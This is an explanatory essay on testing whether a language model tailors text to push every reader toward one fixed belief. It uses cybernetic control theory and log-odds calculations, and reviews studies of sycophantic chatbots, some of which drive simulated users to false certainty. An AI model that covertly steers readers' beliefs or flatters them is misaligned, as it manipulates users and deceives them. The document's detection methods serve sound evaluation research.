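# Compensatory-response tests for whether a language model steers readers toward a fixed belief

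## How cybernetics tells aimed behaviour from other behaviour

A compensatory-response test is a proposed experiment to find out whether a language model, a program trained to predict text, ever chooses words for their effect on the reader's mind. The experimenter varies readers' initial beliefs about a claim, then checks whether the model's text varies in the way that would bring them all to the same final belief. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. Its founders wanted to know how an observer could tell from the outside that a thing's behaviour has an aim.

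A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training runs the model on a very large amount of existing writing and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To produce new text, the computer draws a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Companies that make chatbots train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic graders score well.

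The first stage of training scores a language model's guesses against existing text, so it doesn't reward any effect on a reader. A model could therefore produce the sentences of persuasive writers without anything inside it depending on what a reader thinks. But people often write with aims, and a model may need to represent those aims to predict their writing well. For example, a barrister talks to a sceptical jury differently from a friendly one, so predicting the barrister's next sentence may require an estimate of what the jury believes now and a representation of what the barrister wants it to believe. Later training could also produce aimed behaviour, because raters read the model's answers and score them according to the effect the answers have on them. These general considerations don't establish whether a model steers readers toward a fixed belief. Persuasive output doesn't establish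 it either, since a model could produce such output by copying persuasive text.

### One end state from many beginnings

In the early 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch shook sea urchin embryos apart when they had only two cells. To his surprise, a separated cell grew into a whole larva, small but otherwise normal. *General System Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1968) notes that a normal sea urchin can develop from a complete egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two whole eggs fused together. This is an example of equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. Driesch thought it contradicted physics and concluded that a soul-like factor must foresee the finished organism and direct development toward it.

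Von Bertalanffy's answer relies on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system the starting conditions fix the final state, as the positions of the planets today fix their positions next year. A living thing is an open system, with matter constantly flowing in and out, and open systems that settle into a steady state must show equifinality, which means they reach the same final state from different starting points. For example, if a hospital drip delivers an amount *a* of a drug each hour and the body clears a fraction *k* of whatever is in the blood, the level *x* changes at the rate *a* − *kx*. The level rises when it is below *a*/*k* and falls when it is above, so it approaches *a*/*k* from any starting point, and the gap after *t* hours is the original gap multiplied by e^(−*kt*).

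This makes Driesch's soul unnecessary as an explanation, but it also counts against using equifinality as a sign of aim, because the drug level has no aim. Equifinality also doesn't separate living things from devices, although von Bertalanffy argued that it did. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Equifinality* notes that computer models of such behaviour have made that distinction less clear.

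### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a narrower criterion. They considered only an object's output and how it relates to the object's input, not what the object is made of. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A roulette wheel is designed not to meet this criterion. A clock doesn't meet it either because, although its maker had a purpose, there is no final condition towards which its hands move. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does meet it, and the purpose is intrinsic to how the torpedo runs.

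Unlike the clock, the torpedo uses negative feedback. Suppose a torpedo steers by sound. If the ship's engines are louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, the difference in loudness shrinks, and the rudder straightens. If the ship moves, the difference returns and the rudder responds again. In the essay's words, the behaviour is controlled by "the margin of error at which the object stands". Taylor (1950), in an early critical reply, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, similarly says that the effects of the object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, later wrote loops of this kind as control equations. Positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, adds to the incoming signal and does not correct errors.

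Two of the paper's animal examples apply to written text. In the first, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from the frog to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still call the strike purposeful because signals from the goal are necessary only "at some time", and here they arrive before the movement starts. A chatbot that learns a reader's opinion and then writes a single essay is like the snake, while one in a long conversation is closer to the torpedo because it keeps receiving the reader's replies. In the second example, a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. A model writing an essay to steer a reader toward a belief would need similar prediction, because the essay has not yet affected the reader when the model writes it.

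### Persistence and plasticity

In the following decades, philosophers looked for signs of aimed behaviour that an observer could check without opening the machine. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff required flexibility, meaning that the system must modify its behaviour with respect to its target. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite required that the system move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel developed these ideas into two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, when something disturbs it within a certain range, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on course. A disturbance here is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had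 not compensated.

Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 percent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, both rates change to roughly cancel the added water. In Nagel's formal generalisation, a system is "directively organized" if, when one part changes in a way that would by itself take the system out of its goal state, the other parts change so that it stays in that state or returns to it. The wider the range of changes the system can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

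Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two properties into numbers. For persistence, record the entity's position at regular intervals and call a move good if it ends nearer the goal than it began. Let *G* be the number of good moves and *N* the number of all moves. Something that wanders at random will make good moves by luck, so the measure subtracts *R*, the share that luck alone would produce:

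*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

An entity that moves the right way only by luck scores 0, and one that never moves the wrong way scores 1. On an open line, *R* is one half. Near a wall, *R* differs because the wall limits where anything can go. For example, a bacterium at the edge of a dish tends to move inward whether or not the food in the middle attracts it.

For plasticity, plot the length of each path to the goal against the distance at which it started, fit a straight line, and call its slope *S*. Then:

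*Q* = 1/*S*

An entity that goes straight to its target travels its starting distance, so the slope and *Q* are both 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds four centimetres of travel, *Q* is 0.25.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves (52.3 percent) went up the gradient, giving a persistence of about 0.045. Persistence in most other stretches was close to 0.04. Plasticity was 0.714 for a finishing line partway along and 0.502 for a line nearer the high-concentration end. These plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the line on camera. Lee and McShea doubt that this biases the slope, though losing the longest paths would tend to flatten it and make the bacteria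 look more plastic.

They then asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. The person did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time. Between one and two grid steps from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65 percent) were good, compared with 38 percent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of 0.44. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was higher within about four steps of the source, where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra step of starting distance added five to six steps of searching.

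Lee and McShea warn against ranking the bacteria and the person, because their tasks were quite different. The results support a more modest conclusion, that persistence and plasticity are matters of degree and that more of one need not mean more of the other. The bacteria moved the right way only slightly more than half the time but took fairly economical paths, while the person moved the right way more reliably but took long paths.

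Two conditions on these measurements also apply to readers' beliefs. The experimenter has to know where the goal is before measuring anything, and the starting distances have to vary, because a slope can't be fitted to a single starting distance. The method isn't limited to physical space. Lee and McShea mention the temperature of a house as something that can "move" towards a goal, and a reader's degree of belief can move in the same sense.

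### The ball in the bowl

A ball released on the side of a bowl of thick syrup slides to the bottom without overshooting. Every move brings it closer to the bottom, and its path is as long as its starting distance, so Lee and McShea's formulas give it a perfect 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well ahead of the bacteria and the person. Yet hardly anyone would say the ball has an aim. Lee and McShea know about this problem and set no minimum score for goal-directedness. The ball is the main objection to using persistence and plasticity to distinguish aimed behaviour from other behaviour.

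The cybernetic criterion is also hard to restrict to aimed behaviour. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that a marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and returns there after a nudge, and that a pendulum in gusts of wind behaves the same way. Nagel himself conceded that if such cases counted, the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so would not distinguish some from others.

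Nagel replied by adding the condition that the variables governing a system must be independent of one another. The Watt governor on a steam engine meets this condition. Its pair of weighted arms spins with the engine and spreads apart as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature ties the two together. The engine holds its speed because someone built a connection between them. The ball has no such connection to remove because, as Tugby (2024) explains in *Teleology*, the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces the ball and the force that restores it.

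Not all philosophers accept this requirement. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure" but agrees that its purpose is to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Bedau considers several versions and finds a counterexample to each. For instance, a pendulum with a steel bob hung above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, but no aim. In reply to the argument from the unhitched governor, Bedau says that the bowl can be taken apart too. If it is shattered, displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force, so the marble and bowl meet Nagel's condition after all. Another response, which Tugby's *Teleology* treats with some sympathy, is to count the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree, since it recovers from disturbances inside the bowl but from none outside it.

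Bedau concludes that the marble's behaviour lacks value, since a woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs but nothing benefits from the marble's return. That may be right as an account of purpose in nature, but it is little help with a language model, because a model's text could steer readers toward a belief that benefits nobody.

Even if Bedau is right that Nagel's reply fails as a definition, an experimenter can still use it. If everyone who reads a certain essay on a bridge's safety ends up about 95 percent sure the bridge is safe, whatever they thought beforehand, their beliefs have converged, meaning that they lie closer together than they did at the start. But the essay may work like a bowl. One strong piece of writing, the same for every reader, can move doubters a long way and believers hardly at all. Convergence is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour is aimed. The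 system's own output also has to change in a way that offsets the difference in where the readers began, which is called compensation. If the text is aimed at a middling belief, the reader who thinks the bridge unsafe should get a text that reassures, and the reader who is certain of its safety should get one that raises doubts. This change in the text corresponds to the turning of the torpedo's rudder.

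Text is well suited to this kind of check because it can be separated from the reader, as a governor can be separated from an engine. Any essay can be given to any person, and no law of nature matches reassuring essays to worried readers. When they do match, something on the writer's side has made the connection. Bedau's shattered bowl also has less force here, since an experimenter can give everyone the same text and see how much of the convergence remains.

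### Goals that do not exist

Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959. People have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail. Their searches clearly had an aim, but neither object exists, so no signal from it could have guided the searchers. If purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal, these searches would have had no purpose. The same problem arises in ordinary failures, such as when a homing missile chases a decoy. The missile's goal is still the ship, even though the signals guiding it come from the decoy.

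If behaviour can be aimed at a goal without reaching it, the goal can be hard to identify. Scheffler illustrated this with a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes. The cat would pounce on a mouse, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the crouching fits either goal. We could define the cat's goal by what it would do if a mouse came out, but Tugby shows that this can give the wrong answer. If the owner produced some salmon at that very moment, the cat would abandon the mouse, although it had been waiting for one until then. Judging by actual results can also fail. Douglas Ehring describes a bird of prey that systematically misses slightly and wounds its prey, so an observer who went by results would wrongly conclude that it aims to wound. A language model could mislead an observer in the same way if it consistently overestimated the force of its own arguments,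 because readers would end up short of the belief its text was aimed at.

The most direct answer to Scheffler is to locate the goal inside the system. Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that a feedback system compares its situation with a representation of the target, not with the target itself, as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with the position of a dial. If the dial is set to 30 degrees in a draughty house with a weak boiler, the room may never get that warm, but the boiler still runs, and the dial determines which temperature it is running to reach. The causes of the boiler's behaviour (the dial, the thermometer and the gap between their readings) all exist while it runs, so a goal that is never reached, or that nothing could reach, poses no special difficulty.

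Tugby's *Teleology* doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, and suggests that the notion of representation brings back the talk of purposes that Nagel had hoped to explain away. The notion still seems worth using for language models, because a target belief is a state of mind that the reader has not reached when the model writes and may never reach, so no signal can come from it. A model whose text is aimed at such a belief must therefore contain something that sets the target, as the thermostat's dial does, and an estimate of the reader to compare with it. Both could be present even if an inattentive or stubborn reader's belief never changed, so tests should measure how the text changes from reader to reader as well as what readers end up believing.

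## What a model aiming at a fixed belief would write

Suppose a model writes essays on whether a certain bridge is safe, and aims to leave every reader 60 percent sure that it is. This 60 percent is the target belief. A reader's starting belief is the probability they give to the bridge being safe before reading, and their final belief is the probability they give afterward. To predict what the model would write, we have to work out how strongly a text must argue, and in which direction, to move a reader from a given starting belief to 60 percent.

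### The push each reader needs

Odds are easier to work with here than percentages, because the same argument moves different readers by different numbers of percentage points. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a reader at 80 percent has odds of 4 and a reader at 20 percent has odds of 0.25. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a reader multiplies the odds by a number that depends only on the evidence. This number is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If safe bridges get a clean inspection report three times as often as unsafe ones, a clean report should triple anyone's odds that the bridge is safe.

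Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up on a log-odds scale. The log-odds of a claim is the natural logarithm of its odds. It is zero at 50 percent, positive above and negative below. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses log-odds to describe how a model's preference for one concept over another changes as examples accumulate in the prompt. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses a running sum of log-odds to track whether a model's reasoning is in a reliable state.

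Let the push of a text be how far, and in which direction, it moves a given reader's log-odds. Then

final log-odds = starting log-odds + push

and a text that brings the reader to the target needs

push = target log-odds − starting log-odds

The target of 60 percent has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. A reader who starts at 20 percent has log-odds of −1.39 and so needs a push of 1.79, which multiplies the odds by 6. A reader at 50 percent needs a push of 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. A reader at 80 percent is above the target and needs a push of −0.98, which multiplies the odds by 0.375. The essay for this last reader has to make the bridge seem less safe. It is the most informative of the three, because someone who only wanted people to trust the bridge would have no reason to write it.

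Real readers depart from Bayes' theorem, sometimes in ways that matter a lot for the test, but the theorem gives a definite prediction to start from.

### Four other writers

The table compares the writer who aims at 60 percent with four other imaginary writers. One gives every reader the same mildly favourable essay. An advocate argues strongly that the bridge is safe, whoever is reading. A sycophant shifts the text toward what the reader already believes, adding half of the reader's own log-odds. The last writer aims at 60 percent but closes only half the gap in log-odds. Each cell gives the number by which the text multiplies the reader's odds, then the reader's final belief.

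| Writer | Reader at 20% | Reader at 50% | Reader at 80% | Slope of push on starting log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at 60% | ×6, 60% | ×1.5, 60% | ×0.375, 60% | −1 |
| Same text for all | ×1.5, 27% | ×1.5, 60% | ×1.5, 86% | 0 |
| Advocate | ×6, 60% | ×6, 86% | ×6, 96% | 0 |
| Sycophant | ×0.5, 11% | ×1, 50% | ×2, 89% | +0.5 |
| Closes half the gap | ×2.45, 38% | ×1.22, 55% | ×0.61, 71% | −0.5 |

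The slope in the last column is the change in push when the starting log-odds rises by one. At −1 the push cancels the whole difference between readers, which is full compensation. Between −1 and 0 it cancels part of the difference. At 0 the push does not depend on the starting belief, and above 0 it moves readers further apart. A slope below −1 would overcorrect, leaving the readers who doubted most at the start with the strongest belief.

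The advocate argues much harder than the writer who gives every reader the same text, but their slopes are the same. The average push shows how strongly a writer persuades readers and in which direction, but it gives no information about compensation.

The slope has to be in log-odds because percentages can make an advocate look like someone aiming at a middling belief. The advocate's three readers gain 40, 36 and 16 percentage points, and the gap between the most and least convinced shrinks from 60 points to 36, even though all three shift by the same amount in log-odds. A long run of honest evidence can narrow the percentage gap even more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an unbiased chatbot that ignores the user's opinion and draws its evidence from the world, so that a user who follows Bayes' theorem gets steadily closer to the truth. If twelve such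 pieces of evidence each multiplied the odds by 1.5, a user who began at 20 percent would end at 97 percent, and one who began at 80 percent would end at 99.8. The gap between them would shrink from 60 percentage points to about 3, but it would not change in log-odds.

*BASIL* (2025) also measures sycophancy in log-odds, but for the model's belief rather than the reader's. It compares how far the model's stated probability moves when the prompt attributes a belief to the user with how far it moves when the prompt attributes the same belief to a third party. Someone's opinion can be evidence, so a model that takes it into account isn't necessarily flattering anyone. The sycophant's slope in the table measures the effect on readers, so a model could score high on *BASIL*'s measure even if its text changed no reader's belief.

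The experimenter needs readers both above and below the target. With only the readers at 20 and 50 percent, the writer who aims at 60 percent argues both times that the bridge is safe, and argues harder to the reader at 20 percent. A campaigner who wants everyone to be at least 60 percent sure, and ignores people who already are, would do the same. The reader at 80 percent distinguishes the two writers, because the campaigner leaves this reader alone and the other writer tries to lower their confidence. A straight line fitted to the campaigner's three pushes still has a slope of −0.65, which looks like substantial compensation, so the experimenter also has to check that the push turns negative for readers above the target.

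When readers start on both sides of the target belief, the experimenter can also locate an unstated target. A reader who already holds the target belief needs no push, so a line fitted to the pushes crosses zero at that belief. This works even for the writer who closes half the gap, whose line crosses zero at 60 percent although none of the three readers ends there. The sycophant's line also crosses zero, at 50 percent, but it slopes upward, so readers on either side move away from that point. Lee and McShea's measures require the experimenter to know the goal in advance, so an experimenter who finds a target in one group of readers needs to check it in a new group.

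### The test for the controlled variable

The psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both seem headed for a goal, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo finds a way over a wall. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken uses the comparison to argue that an observer has to see what happens when something gets in the way to tell whether behavior is aimed at a goal. When testing a language model, the reader's starting belief can serve as the obstacle.

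The mathematics comes from Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. Powers's volunteers sat at a screen with a control stick and tried to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots, while a computer moved the bar up and down by a slowly varying random amount. Write *i* for the input quantity (the position of the bar), *o* for the output quantity (the angle of the stick) and *d* for the disturbance (the random amount). Powers described the arrangement with two equations:

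*o* = *f*(*i*)

*i* = *g*(*o*) + *h*(*d*)

The first is the system equation, in which the volunteer's action depends in some unspecified way on what the volunteer sees. The second is the environment equation, in which the position of the bar is the effect of the stick plus the effect of the disturbance. In the simplest version of the experiment, this was *i* = *o* + *d*. The formula for readers has the same form, with the final log-odds as the input quantity, the push as the effect of the output and the starting log-odds as the disturbance.

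Both equations hold at once, so Powers solved them together. Let *U* be the change in output per unit change in input, *V* the change in input per unit change in output, and *i*₀ the value of the input when there is no disturbance. Then

*g*(*o*) = *i*₀ + [*UV*/(1 − *UV*)] × *h*(*d*)

*i* = *i*₀ + *h*(*d*)/(1 − *UV*)

The product *UV* is the loop gain. If it is zero, the disturbance reaches the input unchanged. If it is between 0 and 1, the output adds to the disturbance, which is positive feedback. If it is negative, the output opposes the disturbance. Powers estimated a gain of −30 or more negative for most practised volunteers, which leaves at most 1/31, or about 3 percent, of the disturbance.

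The factor *UV*/(1 − *UV*) corresponds to the slope in the table. A gain of −30 gives a slope of −0.97, or almost full compensation. A gain of −1 gives the slope of the writer who closes half the gap, and a gain of one third gives the sycophant's slope. So compensation, indifference and sycophancy match Powers's negative, zero and positive feedback.

Powers also wanted to find out which quantity a person was controlling when the experimenter didn't know. The procedure, called the test for the controlled variable, starts with a guess. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, uses the example of a beaver building a dam, where the guess might be that the beaver is trying to keep the noise of running water at zero. The experimenter disturbs the guessed quantity, here by playing the sound of water through a loudspeaker, and compares the actual effect with the effect expected if nothing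 opposed it. If the noise stays loud, the guess was wrong. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the guess may be right, and the experimenter tries other disturbances until convinced. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, explains that when a guess fails, the researcher makes another and starts again.

In one experiment Powers put numbers on the comparison. The screen showed four bars, each with its own random disturbance, and the stick moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Each volunteer chose one bar and held it still. For every bar, Powers then calculated a stability factor:

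*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The expected variance is the variance the bar would have if the stick's movements were unrelated to the bar's disturbance, which is the sum of the variances due to each. A score near 0 means nobody is controlling the bar, a negative score means the volunteer's actions steady it, and a positive score means they make it less steady. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, so its typical deviation was between a fifth and a tenth of the expected one. The other bars scored close to 0 in ten-minute runs but anywhere from −1 to +1 in short ones, so short runs can be misleading.

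The same calculation works for the imaginary writers. The advocate and the writer who gives everyone the same text score 0, the sycophant about +0.25, and the writer who closes half the gap about −1.2. A writer who closed three quarters of the gap would score −4, as good as the weaker of Powers's typical results. Full compensation has no finite score, because the final beliefs don't vary.

As a last step, Powers checked that the person had to sense the quantity to control it. When a strip of cardboard covered the chosen bar, the person could no longer control it, and covering the other bars made no difference. The equivalent test hides the reader's starting belief from the language model. If the text still seems to compensate for that belief, something else is producing the pattern.

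The experimenter has to find out which state of the reader stays steady, because the output could respond to the disturbance even if the model were controlling something else. Marken gives the example of a heater placed near a thermostat's sensor, which would change the furnace's output whether the device controlled temperature or humidity. Similarly, essays that vary with readers' beliefs about the bridge might be aimed at keeping readers calm. In Marken's online demonstration *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the player's mouse moves three cartoon characters at once, and the computer works out which one the player is steering on purpose by picking the character whose movements correlate least with its own disturbance. An experimenter could similarly measure readers' beliefs about several claims and look for the claim on which starting and final beliefs correlate least.

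Powers's correlations also show a problem with searching persuasive essays for features that predict readers' final beliefs. In the simpler experiments, the position of the stick typically correlated with the invisible disturbance at more than .99 in magnitude, but at less than .1 with the bar the volunteers were holding steady, even though the bar was their only guide to how to move the stick. Similarly, if the essays brought every reader to the target belief, the final beliefs would hardly differ, and the search would find very little. An experimenter should instead look for a relationship between the essays and the readers' starting beliefs.

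### What the readers contribute

If a system controls its input well, the measured relationship between disturbance and output mostly describes the environment. Powers called this the behavioural illusion. It follows from the equations, because when the loop gain is high the output must cancel the disturbance, and the amount of output required depends on how the output affects the input. Marken's example is a cyclist stopping for a pedestrian. The cyclist brakes with different force on wet and dry roads, and may look more responsive on one of them even though only the road has changed.

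Powers demonstrated this by making the stick's effect no longer proportional to its angle. A tilt large enough to move the bar from the centre to the edge of the screen had three times as much effect per degree as a very slight tilt. Most volunteers noticed nothing and held the bar as steadily as before. But the curve relating the stick to the disturbance became the inverse of the function Powers had programmed, so anyone who took the curve for a law of human behaviour would have been describing the program.

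With essays, the environment is how readers update on evidence. Suppose an independent judge rates how much evidence each essay contains, on the log-odds scale, and readers move only half as far as the evidence warrants. A writer aiming at 60 percent would then have to supply twice as much evidence in each direction, and the slope of the judge's ratings on readers' starting log-odds would be −2. If readers moved twice as far as they should, the slope would be −0.5, even though the writer's aim was the same. Marken's general rule is that the output differs from its undisturbed value by about −*d*/*F*, where *d* is the disturbance and *F* is the effect of one unit of output on the input.

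The length of an essay is a poor substitute for such ratings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that the evidence from examples in a language model's prompt grows less than proportionally with their number. A model playing a reader would therefore probably not shift its belief twice as far for an essay with twice as many examples.

A more serious problem arises if readers discount their own starting beliefs. Suppose they keep only half of their starting log-odds and then add the evidence in the text. A single essay given to all three readers, with evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.22, would take them to 38, 55 and 71 percent. The writer who closes half the gap produces the same final beliefs, but this essay was not adjusted to any reader's starting belief.

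Some language models seem to ignore their starting beliefs, which matters if researchers use them to play the readers. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which covers automated scientific discovery, reports a check in which a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis saw experimental evidence and then gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.51. Formally combining the prior and the evidence gave 0.74. The model relied entirely on the evidence in the prompt, while people tend to hold on to what they already believe. With readers like this model, a single essay would bring everyone to the same belief, and the slope of push on starting log-odds would be −1. A writer aiming at 60 percent would have no reason to vary the essay, so the text couldn't show whether the writer was aiming at a particular belief.

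*AutoDiscovery*'s check is a single diagnostic example, and models differ. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem, which is some reason to use capable models as readers. But it measured the correlation between expected and observed changes, so a model whose changes were all half the proper size could get a perfect score. The experimenter therefore has to measure how the chosen readers respond to a fixed text and compare that slope with the slope for tailored texts. Only the difference between the two slopes can count as compensation. The experimenter can also test whether the tailoring matters by giving a reader an essay written for someone with a different starting belief.

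### One text or several turns

Powers's volunteers could see the bar move while they adjusted the stick, but a model writing a single essay can't see its effect on the reader and correct for it. In *A Cybernetic Model for Research in Human Development* (an essay reprinted in 1989), Powers calls sensing the cause of a disturbance "feed-forward" and describes it as sometimes useful but never essential. For a single essay it is essential, because the model has no other information to guide its corrections.

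The model must then estimate where the reader starts and forecast how far the arguments will move that reader, and it can't correct a mistake in either. Suppose the estimates are right but readers move only half as far as forecast. They end at 38, 55 and 71 percent, as they would if the model had meant to close only half the gap. So a slope of −0.5 could come from a model that aims to close half the gap, or from one that aims to close all of it but overestimates how far readers will move. The crossing point is at 60 percent in both cases, and may be more informative than the slope in experiments with a single essay.

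The same poor forecast matters less in a conversation, because the model can respond to the remaining gap. If each reply closes half of it, the reader who began at 20 percent moves to 38, 49, 55 and then 57 percent, while the one who began at 80 percent moves to 71, 66, 63 and then 61. Powers also worked out that when a system corrects itself in steps, there is an ideal step size that removes the error at once. Larger steps overshoot but still settle down if they are less than twice the ideal size. At twice that size, the system swings back and forth forever. If readers moved one and a half times as far as the model forecast, someone who began at 20 percent would go to 79, then 49, then 65. Over several turns, the model can therefore correct for readers who move much less than forecast, given enough turns, or up to nearly twice as far.

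These figures assume that the model can tell from the replies what the reader believes throughout the conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that language models in strategic games update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first but get worse at this as the interaction goes on. A model might therefore compensate well for a few turns and then lose track of what the reader believes. If another model plays the reader, its beliefs may also become erratic late in the conversation.

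In a conversation, unlike in a single essay, the experimenter could show the reader, but not the model, a news report about cracks in the bridge halfway through. The model could learn of the report's effect only from the reader's replies, just as Powers's volunteers could detect the disturbance only from the movement of the bar. If the model is aiming at 60 percent, its next few replies should become more reassuring, by about as much as the report was alarming.

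Sycophancy also looks different over many turns, because its effects compound. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a mathematical model of a chatbot and a user. In each round the user states an opinion, picked at random according to how likely she thinks each side is. A sycophantic chatbot replies with whichever piece of evidence, true or invented, best supports that opinion. She takes the evidence as impartial and updates by Bayes' theorem. In the main simulations, each sycophantic reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she goes from 50 percent to 99 percent sure once the replies on one side outnumber those on the other by twelve.

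All the simulated users started at 50 percent. When every reply was sycophantic, about half of them became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim within 100 rounds, while others became sure of the true one. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, users became sure of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that the simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either claim. Users end up at opposite extremes because positive feedback amplifies small early differences. In a long enough conversation, even readers who start with identical beliefs could therefore help distinguish compensation from sycophancy, since compensation would keep their beliefs near the target and sycophancy would spread them out.

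## Varying what the reader believes at the start

The experimenter has to know what each reader believes at the start and be able to change that belief without changing anything else. The model can respond only to what it has read about the reader, so in practice the experimenter writes the belief into the prompt. It can appear as an opinion the reader states, a line in a profile, a remark from earlier in the conversation, or a persona whose view the model has to infer. Doubters and believers tend to differ in other ways, such as tone, education and politics, and the model might respond to those differences instead.

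### Opinions the reader states

The simplest prompt gives the reader's opinion in one sentence, such as "I think there is a 20 percent chance that the bridge is safe", and then asks for a short essay on the bridge's safety. Only the number changes from reader to reader. If volunteers described their views in their own words, the doubters might sound anxious, and a model that soothes anxious people would seem to be compensating for their beliefs.

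The wording of an opinion can greatly affect how a model responds to it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models 42,000 factual questions and added a right or wrong opinion about the answer, worded in 21 different ways. Accuracy depended on how confident the opinion sounded and whose opinion it was, but a claim to expertise changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this lowered accuracy from 57 percent to 28 percent, while a wrong answer credited to an unnamed expert lowered it by only 16 points. However, the "we" wording changes the question as well as the opinion, and a model that replies with X has correctly reported what "we" think. The request for an essay should therefore use exactly the same words for every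 reader.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed and was higher for statements than for questions. Giving readers' starting beliefs as percentages helps match their certainty, because readers at 20 and 80 percent are equally far from even odds and so equally certain. But someone can hold an 80 percent belief stubbornly or as a rough guess, so the prompts shouldn't add "definitely" for some readers and "roughly" for others.

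A reader's opinion can also be evidence about the bridge, as *BASIL* recognises. If the model infers that a confident reader may know something, it has a reason to write that reader a more favourable essay, which would partly hide any compensation. One remedy is to make the opinion worthless as evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes prompts in which users admit that they get such things wrong almost every time. These users still have a starting belief that the essay could offset.

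Another remedy is to attribute the opinion to someone other than the reader. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares a user's own claim with the same claim from a friend or another person. In the bridge experiment, the prompt could report that the reader's sister puts the chance at 20 percent and that the reader hasn't formed a view. The sister's opinion is about as good evidence as the reader's would be, but she won't read the essay. If the model is compensating, its essays should offset the reader's belief and not hers.

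The experimenter also needs essays written with no opinion in the prompt, because a model that reassures everyone isn't compensating when it reassures a doubter. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for sycophancy. It keeps the question but neutralises the opinion, so that agreement counts as sycophantic only if the opinion caused it.

### Profiles, earlier conversations and personas

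Some chatbots keep a profile of what they have learned about a user. It can include the reader's view of the bridge, so the reader doesn't have to state it, but it usually includes other details too. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that language models can infer education, age and social class from details such as hobbies and location. The two profiles being compared should therefore be identical except for the line about the bridge.

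The instructions that come with a user profile can also affect a model's answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked models for advice about personal conflicts in which an online forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that suggested no wrongdoing rose by 12 percentage points when the prompt included a student's conversations, and by 45 when it included a profile distilled from those conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference.

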